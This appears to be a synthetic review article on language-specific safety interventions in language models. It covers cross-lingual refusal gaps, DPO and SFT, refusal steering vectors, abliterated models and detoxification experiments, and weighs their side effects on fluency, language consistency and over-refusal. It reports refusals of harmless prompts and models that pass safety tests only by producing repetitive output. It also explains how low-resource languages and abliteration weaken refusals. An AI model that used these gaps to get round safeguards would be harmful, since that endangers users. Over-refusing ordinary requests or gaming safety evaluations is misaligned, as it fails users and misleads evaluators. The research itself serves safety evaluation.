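# Side effects of language-specific safety interventions on fluency and capability in language models

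## Safety measures that depend on language, and how their side effects are measured

A large language model is a program that continues text. It learns to do this from a huge collection of writing, which for most models is mostly English. Its developers then train it further to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, such as for help with fraud. This later training is also mostly in English. Safety training rarely happens in other languages, and where it does, it covers only a few that have plenty of text available, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), an industry brief on testing for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks.

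A model may decline a request in English but answer it in Swahili. Researchers have tried to fix this with language-conditional safety interventions, which are changes to a model's weights or activations that are trained, calibrated or switched on for particular languages. The most common is training on English safety data alone, although few people would call it language-specific. These interventions can also make the model write less fluently, reply in the wrong language, lose knowledge or refuse harmless questions, sometimes in languages that the intervention didn't target.

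### The refusal gap between languages

Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, measured the problem in 23 languages before testing a steering method on it. They grouped the languages by their share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They classed the ten languages with more than 1% as high-resource, the seven with 0.1 to 1% as medium-resource, and the six with less than 0.1% (Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba) as low-resource. Other papers classify languages differently, so these labels mean little without their cut-offs. Polish, for example, is high-resource in this study but low-resource in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026).

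Three open models with seven to nine billion parameters each received 572 harmful and 500 harmless prompts per language. On average, they refused 87.9% of the harmful prompts in high-resource languages, 78.9% in medium-resource ones and 43.9% in low-resource ones. The drop from high- to low-resource languages varied widely by model. Qwen2.5-7B fell from 85.6% to 28.8% and Llama-3.1-8B from 83.5% to 32.5%, while Gemma-2-9B fell only from 94.5% to 70.3%.

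Aziz and colleagues also report selectivity, the refusal rate on harmful prompts minus the refusal rate on harmless ones, because a model that refuses everything also has a high refusal rate. Unmodified Qwen2.5-7B refuses harmful prompts at similar rates in Sinhala (41.4%) and Yoruba (43.5%), but it refuses 11.6% of harmless prompts in Sinhala and 39.8% in Yoruba. Its selectivity is therefore 29.8 points in Sinhala and 3.7 in Yoruba, where it barely distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones.

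Many papers report the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the model answers harmfully, instead of the refusal rate. The two rates need not add up to 100%, because some replies are incoherent, especially in low-resource languages. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorted replies only into refusals and compliance, with no category for incoherent replies. It reported that Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.9% of harmful prompts in English and 82.9% in Yoruba. *SomaliBench Eval* (Dahir, 2026) used a third label, "unclear", for replies that were incoherent, off topic or in another language. The same Llama model refused all 100 harmful prompts in English and 7 of their Somali translations. Of the other 93 Somali replies, 12 engaged with the request and 81 were unclear.

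In *TukaBench*, Akinode, Li and colleagues (2026) compared English with seven African languages and found something similar in larger and more recent models. They counted off-target replies separately, as "deflected".

| Model | Harmful answers, English → African languages | Refusals | Deflected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 39.9% → 38.1% | 56.3% → 17.8% | 3.8% → 44.1% |
| GPT-4o | 16.5% → 23.5% | 79.0% → 60.7% | 4.5% → 15.8% |
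| GPT-5.2 | 5.8% → 9.3% | 90.7% → 83.1% | 3.5% → 7.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.1% → 2.4% | 76.0% → 53.6% | 21.9% → 44.0% |

GPT-3.5 refuses less than a third as often in the African languages as in English, but it doesn't give more harmful answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro shows the same pattern to a lesser degree. In other cases harmful answers do increase, as with Claude Haiku 4.5, whose rate rose from 13.9% in English to 32.6% in the African languages.

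Not every model gives harmful answers more often in other languages than in English. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, gave newer open models 200 harmful English prompts and translations of them. Olmo-3.1-32B gave harmful answers to none of the English prompts and 13.7% of the translations. Qwen3.5-27B stayed at or below 0.5% on both, and Llama-3.3-70B did worse in English (13.0%) than in translation (5.3%). Models therefore differ in how much their safety needs to improve, and so in how large a side effect is worth tolerating.

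### Three kinds of intervention

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers (4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B) and passes the lists through a stack of layers (32 in that model). Each layer adds its output to these numbers. The numbers computed while the model processes a prompt are called activations, and they change with every prompt. The weights are the billions of numbers that determine what each layer adds. Training adjusts the weights, which otherwise stay fixed. A neuron is a single unit inside a layer, with one activation. Researchers call a neuron a language neuron if it is active mainly for one language or a few, and a safety neuron if it contributes strongly to refusing harmful requests and little to ordinary answers.

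**Training on safety data in chosen languages.** Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) takes examples of the desired reply and adjusts the weights to make those replies more probable. Direct preference optimization (DPO) works on pairs of replies to the same prompt. In the dataset that Krasnodębska and colleagues built, the preferred reply is always a refusal and the rejected one is a harmful answer. For a prompt x with preferred reply y⁺ and rejected reply y⁻, DPO minimises

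−log σ( β · [ log p(y⁺|x)/p₀(y⁺|x) − log p(y⁻|x)/p₀(y⁻|x) ] )

where p is the probability under the model in training, p₀ the probability under a frozen copy of the starting model, σ the logistic function, and β a constant that governs how far the model may drift from the copy. In words, training pushes the preferred reply up and the rejected one down, both relative to where they began.

This formula has no term for language, so if every preferred reply in the data is an English refusal, the training rewards writing in English as well as refusing. It would therefore be unsurprising if the model refused Slovak prompts in English, though this alone does not prove that it will. Some training experiments start from an abliterated model, one whose refusals have been largely removed, so that any safety that appears afterwards must come from the training under test.

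**Adding a steering vector while the model runs.** This leaves the weights alone. A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to the activations during generation in order to change the behaviour. For refusals they usually compute it as a difference of means. They run a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless prompts through the model (Wang and colleagues used 128 of each per language), record the activations at one layer near the end of each prompt, average each set, and subtract:

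v = (mean over harmful prompts) − (mean over harmless prompts)

The resulting vector v is called the refusal direction, or the harmfulness direction by Aziz and colleagues. To encourage refusal, an operator adds it to the activations h at the layer where it was computed, giving h + λv, where λ sets the strength. Since the weights never change, the operator can turn the vector on or off for a single language or prompt. Wang and colleagues found that refusal directions computed in different languages are nearly parallel, so a vector computed from English prompts can also encourage refusal in Thai. For the same reason, a vector intended for Thai may also affect other languages if it stays on.

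**Changing a small set of weights.** These methods assume that safety behaviour sits in a small, identifiable part of the model. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 studies, describes two examples. Sparse Weight Editing finds the few weights that carry refusal in a language where the model is already safe. It then calculates, in one step and without training, a transformation that moves harmful prompts in low-resource languages into the region of activations where the model refuses. Soteria finds the attention heads (components that carry information from one token to another) most responsible for harmful output in a given language and alters only those. A small edit ought to do little collateral damage, but a component that matters for safety in Bengali may also help to produce Bengali, and counting the edited weights does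 not show whether it does.

### Four side effects, and spillover

Papers often group all side effects under "utility" or "general performance". These terms cover at least four different problems, and a model can have one without the others.

Worse text is the most obvious. Fluency means how natural and grammatical a reply is. One way to measure it is to have another model act as judge: Krasnodębska and colleagues had a large open model score short replies from 1 to 5. The alternative is perplexity, a measure of how surprised a language model is by a text. For a text of N tokens it is

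exp( −(1/N) · Σ log p(token | preceding tokens) )

so if the scoring model gives every token a probability of one in twenty, the perplexity is 20. Lower usually means more fluent. The exception is repetitive text, which is easy to predict and so scores well however bad it is to read. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2024), in *Cross-Lingual Transfer of Debiasing and Detoxification in Multilingual LLMs*, guard against this with a diversity score, the proportion of distinct words in a reply that did not already occur in the prompt. They also take the median perplexity, because a few broken replies would otherwise swamp the mean, and they score only replies that are entirely in the language of the prompt. This last rule is sensible, and it also makes the fluency score blind to language switching.

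Language models used as judges can also be unreliable. The Frontier Model Forum brief cites joint tests by several governments' AI safety institutes in which model judges diverged from human experts on safety labels in several languages, most of all in Japanese and Telugu. Their judgments of grammar in small languages are unlikely to be much more reliable.

A reply can be fluent but in the wrong language, as when a model answers a Slovak question in English. Language consistency measures this failure as the share of replies that an automatic language identifier classifies as being in the language of the prompt. It does not distinguish a good Slovak answer from Slovak nonsense, and it can miss mixtures of related languages. For example, one of the Slovak refusals that Krasnodębska and colleagues print as an example of their training data opens with a Czech verb, although the data had passed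 through a language filter.

To measure lost knowledge or reasoning, researchers mostly use Global-MMLU, a multilingual set of multiple-choice exam questions, and sometimes MGSM, a set of translated school maths problems. A multiple-choice test requires very little writing, so a model can keep its score while its prose gets much worse. Guessing among four options yields 25%, and Aziz and colleagues found that unmodified Qwen2.5-7B scores between 26.2% and 28.0% in Swahili, Amharic, Sinhala and Yoruba, so an intervention that leaves those scores intact has preserved little measurable ability. Global-MMLU also has no Slovak, Slovenian or Latvian. Exam questions rarely trigger a model's safety behaviour, as Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) point out in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, so they reveal little about how the model handles harmless questions that sound dangerous.

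That last case is over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, which papers report as a share of harmless prompts. Ordinary instructions give low rates, while benchmarks of borderline cases are designed to give higher ones. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (2025) introduced one such benchmark, with 8,400 seemingly toxic prompts in seven languages. Neuwinger and colleagues made harmless versions of harmful prompts by replacing the dangerous words. GPT-OSS-20B, among the safest models they tested, refused 31.8% of these versions in one set and 45.1% in another. Some of those refusals may have been reasonable, because safety experts who spoke the languages checked a sample for the study and endorsed 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "harmless" ones.

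Measuring over-refusal also requires a way to recognise refusals. *AfriGuard* (2026) tested a multilingual refusal detector with no coverage of African languages and measured an F1 score (which combines precision and recall, with a maximum of 100) below 70, compared with more than 90 for a detector trained on such languages. A difference of a few points in over-refusal could be an artefact if it was measured with the weaker detector. Refusal counts also miss answers that comply but leave out useful detail. To catch these, Yoon and colleagues compare answers directly, and define Safety Cost as how often a judge finds an unaligned model's answer to a harmless prompt more helpful than the aligned model's.

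Spillover occurs when any of these effects appears in a language that the intervention did not target. It can be beneficial, as when training in Spanish makes a model safer in Portuguese. Researchers can look for spillover by keeping some languages, called held-out languages, out of the safety training and using them only for testing. They can test only languages that have a benchmark. An average over many languages can also hide a collapse in one of them, which is a good reason to follow the Frontier Model Forum's advice to report each language separately.

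### A hundred safe replies

In a hypothetical case, a team trains a model on English refusals and tests it with 100 harmful prompts in Slovak. All 100 replies are safe, but 60 are in English.

The attack success rate is 0 out of 100. If a paper reported only this number, the training would look like a complete success in Slovak. But language consistency is 40%, because most of the refusals are in English. If some of the prompts came from people asking about ways to hurt themselves, a good refusal would tell them where to find help, but those who don't read English couldn't understand the English ones. The model may also have begun to answer harmless questions in English, such as questions about tax forms. The attack success rate wouldn't show this, because it counts only harmful requests.

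The other measures may not detect this problem either. If the team scores fluency only on Slovak text, the score excludes the 60 English replies and covers only the remaining 40. If those 40 came from easier prompts, measured fluency could even rise. Global-MMLU has no Slovak questions, so it can't test the model in Slovak. The over-refusal rate might be zero, since an English answer to a harmless question still counts as an answer.

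Krasnodębska and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-20B as its developer released it and found that it gave harmful answers to 1.45% of Slovak prompts, one of the lowest rates in their comparison. However, only 15.0% of its replies were in Slovak, and it nearly always returned the same one-line refusal in English.

### Why the comparison must be before and after, in the same language

The 40% in the invented case shows a side effect only if the score was clearly higher before the training. If the model had answered all 100 prompts in Slovak, the training lowered language consistency by 60 points. If it had answered 45 in Slovak, the training lowered it by perhaps 5 points, a difference well within chance for 100 prompts, and most of the problem was already present in the model the team started from. Comparing Slovak with English after the training can't distinguish these cases, because English would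 be near 100% in both.

Models vary widely in how well they handle non-English text before any intervention. Neplenbroek and colleagues examined seven instruction-tuned models and found that, on average over languages, they continued non-English text in the right language between 15.1% and 82.7% of the time. The quality of replies also varies. As a control, Dahir gave 50 harmless Somali prompts to the four models in his study. Llama-3.1-8B replied helpfully to 2% of them and Gemma-2-9B, the best of the four, to 32%. Garbled Somali replies to harmful prompts are therefore not evidence that safety training caused the garbling.

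Comparing results within one language also cancels out some measurement error. The judge used by Aziz and colleagues agreed with human labels 92.5% of the time in an audit, and its errors tended to be replies wrongly labelled as refusals. If this bias is the same size before and after the intervention, the measured change in the refusal rate is still about right, even though both rates are too high. The errors no longer cancel out when the intervention changes the kind of text being judged, for instance by turning Somali replies into English ones.

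The measured side effect also depends on which model is the baseline. In the experiments of Krasnodębska and colleagues, the ordinary Llama-3.1-8B chat model replied in Slovak to 99.9% of Slovak test prompts, and the abliterated version from which they began their training did so for 73.8%. After DPO on English data alone, attack success in Slovak fell to 3.63%, but language consistency, the share of replies in Slovak, fell to 23.4%. That is a drop of about 50 points from the abliterated model and more than 76 from the chat model that people use, though part of the larger drop occurred before the safety training began.

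## Detoxifying a model in English: effects on text in other languages

Before the Slovak refusal experiments, researchers had tried English-only training for detoxification, a related problem. Detoxification aims to stop a model from writing insults, threats, slurs and sexually explicit text. The usual test gives the model the opening of an offensive sentence and scores what it writes next. The model should finish the sentence inoffensively in the same language, rather than refuse.

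Neplenbroek and colleagues (first posted December 2024, revised 2025) measured how detoxifying a model in English affects its text in 19 other languages. They started with seven instruction-tuned models and excluded three (Llama 3, Mistral 0.3 and the smaller of two Gemma 2 models) that often switched out of the prompt's language even before detoxification. Of the remaining four, Aya 23 and Aya Expanse were deliberately trained in 23 languages, Llama 3.1 8B was instruction-tuned in eight, and Gemma 2 9B was trained mostly on English. The results therefore apply to models that were already fairly good at staying in the prompt's language.

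### Four English datasets and how the study scored the results

The study had two aims, to reduce toxicity and to reduce stereotypes, and used two English datasets for each.

| Dataset | Aim | Content | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | Fewer stereotypes | Sentences rewritten with a different gender, race or age | 98,000 pairs |
| BiasDPO | Fewer stereotypes | Prompts with a biased and an unbiased reply | 1,100 prompts |
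| Jigsaw | Less toxicity | Reader comments from news sites that few annotators found toxic | 98,000 sentences |
| DetoxDPO | Less toxicity | Wikipedia passages with a toxic and a non-toxic continuation | 25,000 prompts |

The team used Panda and Jigsaw for SFT and the other two datasets for DPO. To separate the effect of the method from that of the data, they also ran SFT on the preferred replies in the DPO datasets. However, the learning rate (which controls how far each step moves the weights) was 30 times as high for SFT as for DPO, and this difference could explain some of the damage after SFT.

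The preferred texts in DetoxDPO are also not very good. In the study's printed example, the prompt describes a song that entered the charts in 2010, but the preferred continuation places it on singles from the 1990s and then introduces a translation from Russian. Training a model towards such text could make it less fluent in any language.

To measure toxicity, Neplenbroek and colleagues took offensive sentence openings in 17 languages from the RTP-LX benchmark and had each model write 25 short continuations of each. Perspective API, an automatic classifier, scored every continuation from 0 to 1. The team kept the highest score for each opening and averaged these scores.

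They tested language ability on up to 1,000 harmless everyday sentences per language, such as "The door was already open." A continuation passed the language consistency test only if every sentence was in the prompt's language. They computed perplexity with a separate multilingual model, mT5-XL, and tested question answering with Global-MMLU. The changes in fluency and diversity cover only continuations that were in the right language both before and after the training, so they may understate the damage.

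### Less toxicity after DPO, and more after SFT

DPO on DetoxDPO reduced toxicity in non-English text in all four models. SFT increased that toxicity in all four, even when it used the preferred continuations from the same dataset.

| Model | Before | After DPO | After SFT on Jigsaw | After SFT on DetoxDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya 23 | 0.541 | 0.318 | 0.570 | 0.576 |
| Aya Expanse | 0.472 | 0.284 | 0.535 | 0.534 |
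| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.539 | 0.341 | 0.571 | 0.566 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.495 | 0.442 | 0.559 | 0.571 |

DPO cut the score by about 40% in the Aya models, 37% in Llama and a tenth in Gemma. (Gemma's starting score may really be 0.481, since two figures in the study's appendix appear to have changed places. Its improvement would then be smaller still.)

The side effects of DPO differed by model. Both Aya models continued in the prompt's language as often as before, but wrote less fluently. Llama 3.1 switched out of the prompt's language more often. In one example, it continued a Spanish prompt with toxic Spanish text before DPO, and with harmless text that was not in Spanish afterwards. The study shows the sizes of these changes only in charts, without exact figures. During Llama's DPO training, perplexity rose gradually, question-answering performance fell very slightly, and diversity fell at first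 but then recovered, ending above its starting point in non-English languages.

Language switching could in principle make toxicity appear to fall, because the score counts only continuations in the prompt's language, and the worst of 15 continuations is usually milder than the worst of 25. This makes little difference for Llama, whose score still fell from 0.551 to 0.367 when Neplenbroek and colleagues counted continuations in every language. The Aya models didn't switch more often, so their improvement must have another cause. Two people who read the most and least toxic continuations noticed one such cause. After DPO, the models often treated the offensive opening as a quotation in a news report and continued the report.

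Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to reduce toxicity lowered question-answering performance, language consistency and diversity. Continuations that stayed in the right language became more fluent as measured by perplexity, but because diversity fell, part of that gain may come from copying the prompt. After SFT on Jigsaw, Gemma 2 9B responded to an Italian prompt containing an antisemitic threat by translating the threat into English, so the reply was in the wrong language and still toxic.

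SFT worked better than DPO against stereotypes. SFT on Panda reduced bias on nearly every test, but question-answering performance dropped sharply and the models more often responded in a different language from the prompt. DPO on the much smaller BiasDPO dataset reduced bias on all the tests only in the Aya models, which again became less fluent. Neplenbroek and colleagues conclude that whenever the benefit carried over from English, at least one measure of language ability got worse.

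### Pretraining data predicts the benefit, but only loosely

Toxicity fell more in French, Portuguese, German and Swedish than in most other languages, but it fell little in Dutch, which is also close to English. Neplenbroek and colleagues found no significant relationship between the size of the fall and a language's similarity to English in family, geography or syntax. The most consistent predictor was the language's share of Common Crawl, which they used as a stand-in for its share of each model's pretraining data.

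The rank correlation between that share and the change in toxicity was −0.40 for Llama 3.1 and −0.30 for Gemma 2 9B. For their base versions, before instruction tuning, it was −0.44 and −0.60. These negative correlations mean that toxicity fell further in languages with more data. In the Aya models the correlation was close to zero (−0.12 and 0.04), and it stayed close to zero when the shares came from a dataset those models had certainly trained on.

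A rank correlation of −0.40 accounts for only about 16% of the variation in ranks. The study reports it as significant at the 1% level, which it could not be with one data point for each of 16 languages, so the test presumably used a finer breakdown. The correlations also concern only the drop in toxicity, so they show that languages with little data tend to benefit less, not that they lose more fluency or consistency.

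### An earlier study with a more hopeful conclusion

Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, had already run DPO on the same English pairs, using six base models and the same benchmark in 17 languages. In mGPT, a small multilingual model, the chance that at least one of 25 continuations was toxic fell from 46.8% to 3.9%. They had reason to expect little effect in other languages, because earlier research had found that English training against malicious instructions protects them poorly.

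| Model | At least one toxic continuation in 25 | Perplexity | Distinct words (share) |
|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT 1.3B | 46.8% → 3.9% | 18.74 → 23.68 | 0.520 → 0.487 |
| BLOOM 1.7B | 45.6% → 6.3% | 18.56 → 25.38 | 0.518 → 0.522 |
| BLOOM 7.1B | 49.2% → 14.5% | 19.07 → 21.59 | 0.513 → 0.520 |
| Llama 2 7B | 55.5% → 21.4% | 14.31 → 17.01 | 0.569 → 0.530 |
| Llama 3 8B | 64.2% → 20.1% | 16.27 → 19.93 | 0.527 → 0.475 |
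| Aya 23 8B | 56.8% → 23.2% | 15.84 → 18.32 | 0.509 → 0.428 |

Perplexity rose by 13% to 37% in all six models, and the share of distinct words fell in four of them. A higher learning rate removed more toxicity but raised perplexity further, so the people training a model can partly control how much fluency it loses.

Li and colleagues also reported little loss on multilingual tasks. They tested only BLOOM 7.1B, the model whose perplexity had risen least, on three benchmarks in Vietnamese, Russian, Hindi and Chinese. No score fell by more than 0.07 percentage points, and most rose slightly. However, the model's scores on a multilingual version of the MMLU exam questions were between 27% and 29% before and after detoxification, so close to guessing that they had little room to fall.

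The two studies' results are more similar than their conclusions suggest. Both trained Aya 23 on DetoxDPO. The model's average worst-of-25 toxicity fell from 0.559 to 0.303 in the earlier study and from 0.541 to 0.318 in the later one, and it became less fluent in both. Diversity fell in the earlier study and rose in the later one, but the studies define it differently. Li and colleagues count distinct words and word sequences, while Neplenbroek and colleagues count words that weren't in the prompt. A model that copied the prompt less but repeated itself more would produce both results.

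The two studies offer different lessons mainly because they addressed different questions. Li and colleagues tested whether detoxification training in English makes a model's output in other languages less toxic, and it does. They did not report language consistency, on which Llama 3.1 did badly in the later study. Base models like theirs can also lose language consistency, as the base version of Gemma 2 9B did to a large degree in the later experiments. Li and colleagues also measured fluency on continuations of toxic prompts, where successful detoxification is bound to change the text. The later study used harmless sentences, which are closer to what an ordinary user would notice. Its results on them support its advice to detoxify in the language concerned, especially where pretraining data are scarce.

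### Training in nine languages in turn

If English-only data causes the damage, training in another language might avoid it. In *Breaking mBad!*, Beniwal, Kim and colleagues (2025) ran SFT separately for each of nine languages, using 300 non-toxic sentences in that language, and tested each resulting model in all nine. In Aya Expanse, Spanish training reduced average toxicity the most, from 22.2 to 12.4 on a 100-point scale. English training increased it slightly, to 24.4, which fits the failure of English SFT in the larger study.

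Their perplexity tables give the score before training minus the score after, so a negative entry means that perplexity rose. Aya Expanse, for example, started with an Arabic perplexity of 13.7, and its entry after Spanish training is −90.5. Subtracting in the other order would imply a final perplexity below zero, which is impossible. The table below reverses the signs, so a plus means higher perplexity. It covers Aya Expanse on the largest test set, 300 toxic sentences per language.

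| Trained in | Amharic | Arabic | German | English | Spanish | Hindi | Russian | Ukrainian | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Before training* | 14 | 14 | 79 | 22 | 92 | 9 | 10 | 13 | 25 |
| Amharic | +6 | 0 | +7 | +2 | +8 | +1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Arabic | −1 | −4 | −15 | +3 | −20 | −2 | −1 | −2 | −9 |
| German | +5 | +4 | −50 | +8 | −74 | +6 | +10 | +4 | −8 |
| English | +7 | +2 | 0 | +26 | +3 | +12 | +13 | +10 | −5 |
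| Spanish | +20 | +91 | +45 | +105 | +33 | +92 | +146 | +91 | +90 |
| Hindi | −2 | −2 | +2 | +2 | +24 | −2 | 0 | −1 | −4 |
| Russian | +7 | 0 | +4 | +3 | +10 | 0 | +1 | 0 | −2 |
| Ukrainian | −2 | 0 | −12 | +4 | −36 | +9 | +1 | −2 | −5 |
| Chinese | −1 | −3 | −6 | +6 | +2 | −2 | −1 | −3 | −11 |

Training in Spanish reduced toxicity the most, but it raised perplexity in all nine languages, including Spanish. Training in German reduced toxicity almost as much and lowered average perplexity by 10.6 points, but perplexity fell only in German, Spanish and Chinese. It rose in the other six languages and doubled in Russian.

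Beniwal and colleagues say Hindi and Russian are the languages most affected, whatever the training language, but most of that effect comes from the Spanish run. Without it, the average rise in perplexity is under three points in each. English was the only language that got worse after all nine kinds of training. The same is true on 100 neutral test sentences, and on 100 toxic ones English got worse after seven of the nine. These results don't fit the paper's summary that perplexity improved for high- and medium-resource languages but not for low-resource ones.

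Training had larger effects on another of their models, BLOOM 7.1B. Its pretraining data contained no Amharic, German, Russian or Ukrainian, and training in any of these four languages raised its average perplexity on the same test set from 65 to between about 250 and 930. Training in the other five languages, which were all in its pretraining data, lowered the average. Lack of pretraining data can't be the whole explanation, though, because Aya Expanse was pretrained on plenty of Spanish.

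These perplexity figures are not robust. The models went through the same 300 sentences 20 times, and Beniwal and colleagues calculated perplexity with the fine-tuned models, so the training changed the scorer as well as the model under test. In Aya 23, English training lowered Amharic perplexity from 28.1 to 10.4 on the 300 toxic sentences but raised it from 12.9 to 213.4 on the additional 100. A few broken replies could explain a contradiction this large.

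### Forgetting and shared toxicity neurons

Neplenbroek and colleagues attribute the damage to catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses earlier learning as it trains on new data. On this account, the model gets worse at other languages because the new data is only in English.

Their SFT results support this. Training on Jigsaw failed to detoxify the models but made them leave the prompt's language more often, so training on English text is enough by itself to cause switching. Language consistency did not fall in the same way when they tested the models in English, which is what forgetting would predict.

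But in English, question answering and diversity fell after SFT, and fluency fell after DPO. A lack of training data in other languages can't explain losses in English, so some of the damage probably comes from training on a narrow kind of text, whatever its language. Spanish perplexity also rose after Spanish training, which supports this explanation. The Aya models stayed in the prompt's language after the same English-only DPO training that made Llama 3.1 switch, possibly because their multilingual training was broader.

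After DPO, Llama may switch languages because it has become more likely to start in English, rather than because it has forgotten how to write in Spanish. Its question answering barely declined during DPO, so it seems to have kept its understanding of the other languages. Explicitly telling it to write in Spanish would help to separate the two explanations, which are also possible when a model switches language after refusal training.

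To explain the benefit, Li and colleagues proposed that languages share the neurons that produce toxic text. They trained a simple classifier on mGPT's activations to recognise toxic English comments. Of the model's 196,608 neurons, they found 36 that were active on toxic English prompts and whose output pointed in the same direction as the classifier. Some of these promote words on the same theme, such as sex or corruption, in several languages. When the team reduced the activations of all 36, average toxicity across 17 languages fell from 0.175 to 0.032. When they increased the activations of four of them, the model continued harmless openings in Chinese, French and Spanish with obscene text. DPO had reduced the activity of the same 36 neurons in every language.

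This is good evidence that one English intervention can reduce toxicity in many languages, at least in mGPT. It doesn't explain why Llama would stop writing in Spanish, so it complements the forgetting account. The effect may not hold equally in all models. In mGPT, toxicity fell most in languages whose sentences the model represents similarly to their English equivalents (a correlation of 0.73). Neplenbroek and colleagues found a similar relationship in Gemma 2 but the opposite relationship in Aya Expanse.

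In *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification*, Dong, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied harmful requests rather than offensive sentence openings, and made targeted edits to the models' weights. For most models, edits made in English did little to improve safety in other languages, so not every English intervention changes what the model shares across languages.

They also found that a model can pass a safety test because its output has become repetitive. After strong edits, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Ministral 8B gave almost no unsafe answers, but they produced almost nothing but repetition, such as the word "car" over and over. This probably did not happen to the DPO models that Neplenbroek and colleagues trained, because those models' non-English text became more diverse. The perplexity scores of Beniwal and colleagues cannot rule it out, because repetitive text also has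 low perplexity.

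## Training refusals in one language at a time: the RefusEU experiments

English-only detoxification made some models switch out of the prompt's language more often. Refusal training can do the same, and Krasnodębska and colleagues measured by how much. They trained two Llama models, with 8 billion (8B) and 70 billion (70B) parameters, to refuse harmful requests, and varied which of 12 European languages the training data contained.

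### The dataset and the training runs

Their dataset, RefusEU, covers six languages they class as high-resource (English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese) and six they class as low-resource (Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian). In each training item, the harmful question, preferred refusal and rejected answer are all in the same language.

Language models wrote all of the RefusEU data. A model was given a specific crime and a style, such as slang or role play, and wrote a question about how to commit the crime. The team kept a question only if two safety classifiers both labelled it unsafe. Llama-3.1-70B then wrote the refusals and was instructed to explain why each request was harmful. An abliterated version of the same model wrote the rejected answers. This produced 2,889 training items and 1,400 test questions per language.

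Krasnodębska and colleagues acknowledge that synthetic data may miss how people in each country really write. One researcher checked 100 items per language, but read them in machine translation, which hides clumsy grammar and mixed languages. All 1,200 refusals were genuine. The rejected answers were less reliable. In Polish, 96% were dangerous, compared with 63% in French and Latvian and 57% in German.

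The team trained both models with DPO on four mixes of the data:

- balanced: all 12 languages (34,668 pairs)
- high-resource only: six languages (17,334 pairs)
- English only (2,889 pairs)
- no English: the other 11 languages (31,779 pairs)

They also trained the 8B model on each of the other 11 languages alone. The four mixes differ in size as well as language, so the balanced models saw twelve times as many pairs as the English-only ones. The single-language runs all used 2,889 pairs, which makes them easier to compare with each other.

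### Where the 8B model came from

Both models started out abliterated. Krasnodębska and colleagues describe them as versions of Llama 3.1 Instruct, Meta's chat model, but their footnote for the 8B model links to *NeuralDaredevil-8B-abliterated*. According to its Hugging Face page, that model is a DPO fine-tune of the abliterated version of Daredevil-8B. Daredevil-8B is a merge, a weighted combination of the parameters of nine fine-tuned Llama 3 8B models, according to Hugging Face's *Daredevil-8B* page. Its maker built it to score well on the MMLU exam questions, and it existed by May 2024, two months before Llama 3.1 came out.

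Meta intended Llama 3 for use in English and listed other languages as out of scope. Llama 3.1 supports eight languages, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). These include all six of RefusEU's high-resource languages and none of its low-resource ones. *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the Llama 3 8B chat model often switched language in the middle of a conversation test, mostly to English, whereas Llama 3.1 8B almost never did.

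If the footnote is right, the ordinary Llama-3.1-8B chat model isn't an earlier stage of the model the team trained. Its 99.9% language consistency in Slovak is therefore not a baseline for the training, and the 76-point gap between it and the English-only model partly reflects a difference between model families. The fair comparison is with the abliterated checkpoint, which already replied in Slovak to only 73.8% of Slovak prompts.

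The comparison between the 8B and 70B models is also harder to interpret, because only the larger one comes from Llama 3.1. Any difference between them could be due to size or to Meta's multilingual training. The 2025 study of language confusion gives some reason to suspect the training, since a Llama 3 8B model with extra multilingual instruction tuning almost always stayed in the right language. But Llama 3.1 8B switched language more often after English-only detoxification, so multilingual training doesn't fully protect a small model.

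### All four mixes made the models much safer

The table gives the attack success rate on the RefusEU test questions, in per cent, averaged over the languages in each group.

| Training data | 8B, high-resource | 8B, low-resource | 70B, high-resource | 70B, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (abliterated) | 59.8 | 59.0 | 67.2 | 68.7 |
| Balanced | 1.1 | 6.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| High-resource only | 2.6 | 3.8 | 0.6 | 5.2 |
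| English only | 1.8 | 3.3 | 1.2 | 9.1 |
| No English | 1.4 | 2.9 | 1.2 | 2.9 |

The balanced mix was the safest for the 70B model. Krasnodębska and colleagues write that this was also true of the 8B model, but in their figures, averaged over all 12 languages, the balanced mix gave that model the highest rate of the four (3.52%) and the mix without English gave it the lowest (2.13%). They report only one run per mix, so gaps this small might not reappear in a second run.

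The RefusEU paper concludes that English-only training isn't enough to make a model safe in other languages. After such training, Llama 3.1 70B still gave harmful answers to 13.5% of Slovak prompts and 19.8% of Slovenian ones. It did much better in Polish (2.1%) and Czech (3.2%). Llama 3.1 doesn't officially support any of these four languages, so official support can't be the only factor.

The 8B results are harder to reconcile with the conclusion. After the same training, the smaller, more English-centred model gave harmful answers to only 3.6% of Slovak prompts and 2.1% of Slovenian ones. It would be surprising if it had learned to refuse in Slovenian better than the 70B model. More likely, it often didn't reply in Slovenian at all.

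### Why an English refusal counts as safe

Two classifiers, Llama Guard 3 and PolyGuard, labelled each reply to measure attack success, and GPT-4o-mini decided when they disagreed. GPT-4o-mini's instructions list 14 kinds of harmful content to check for. They include no check on the reply's language, so a refusal in English to a Slovak question passes, and so would an irrelevant or garbled reply.

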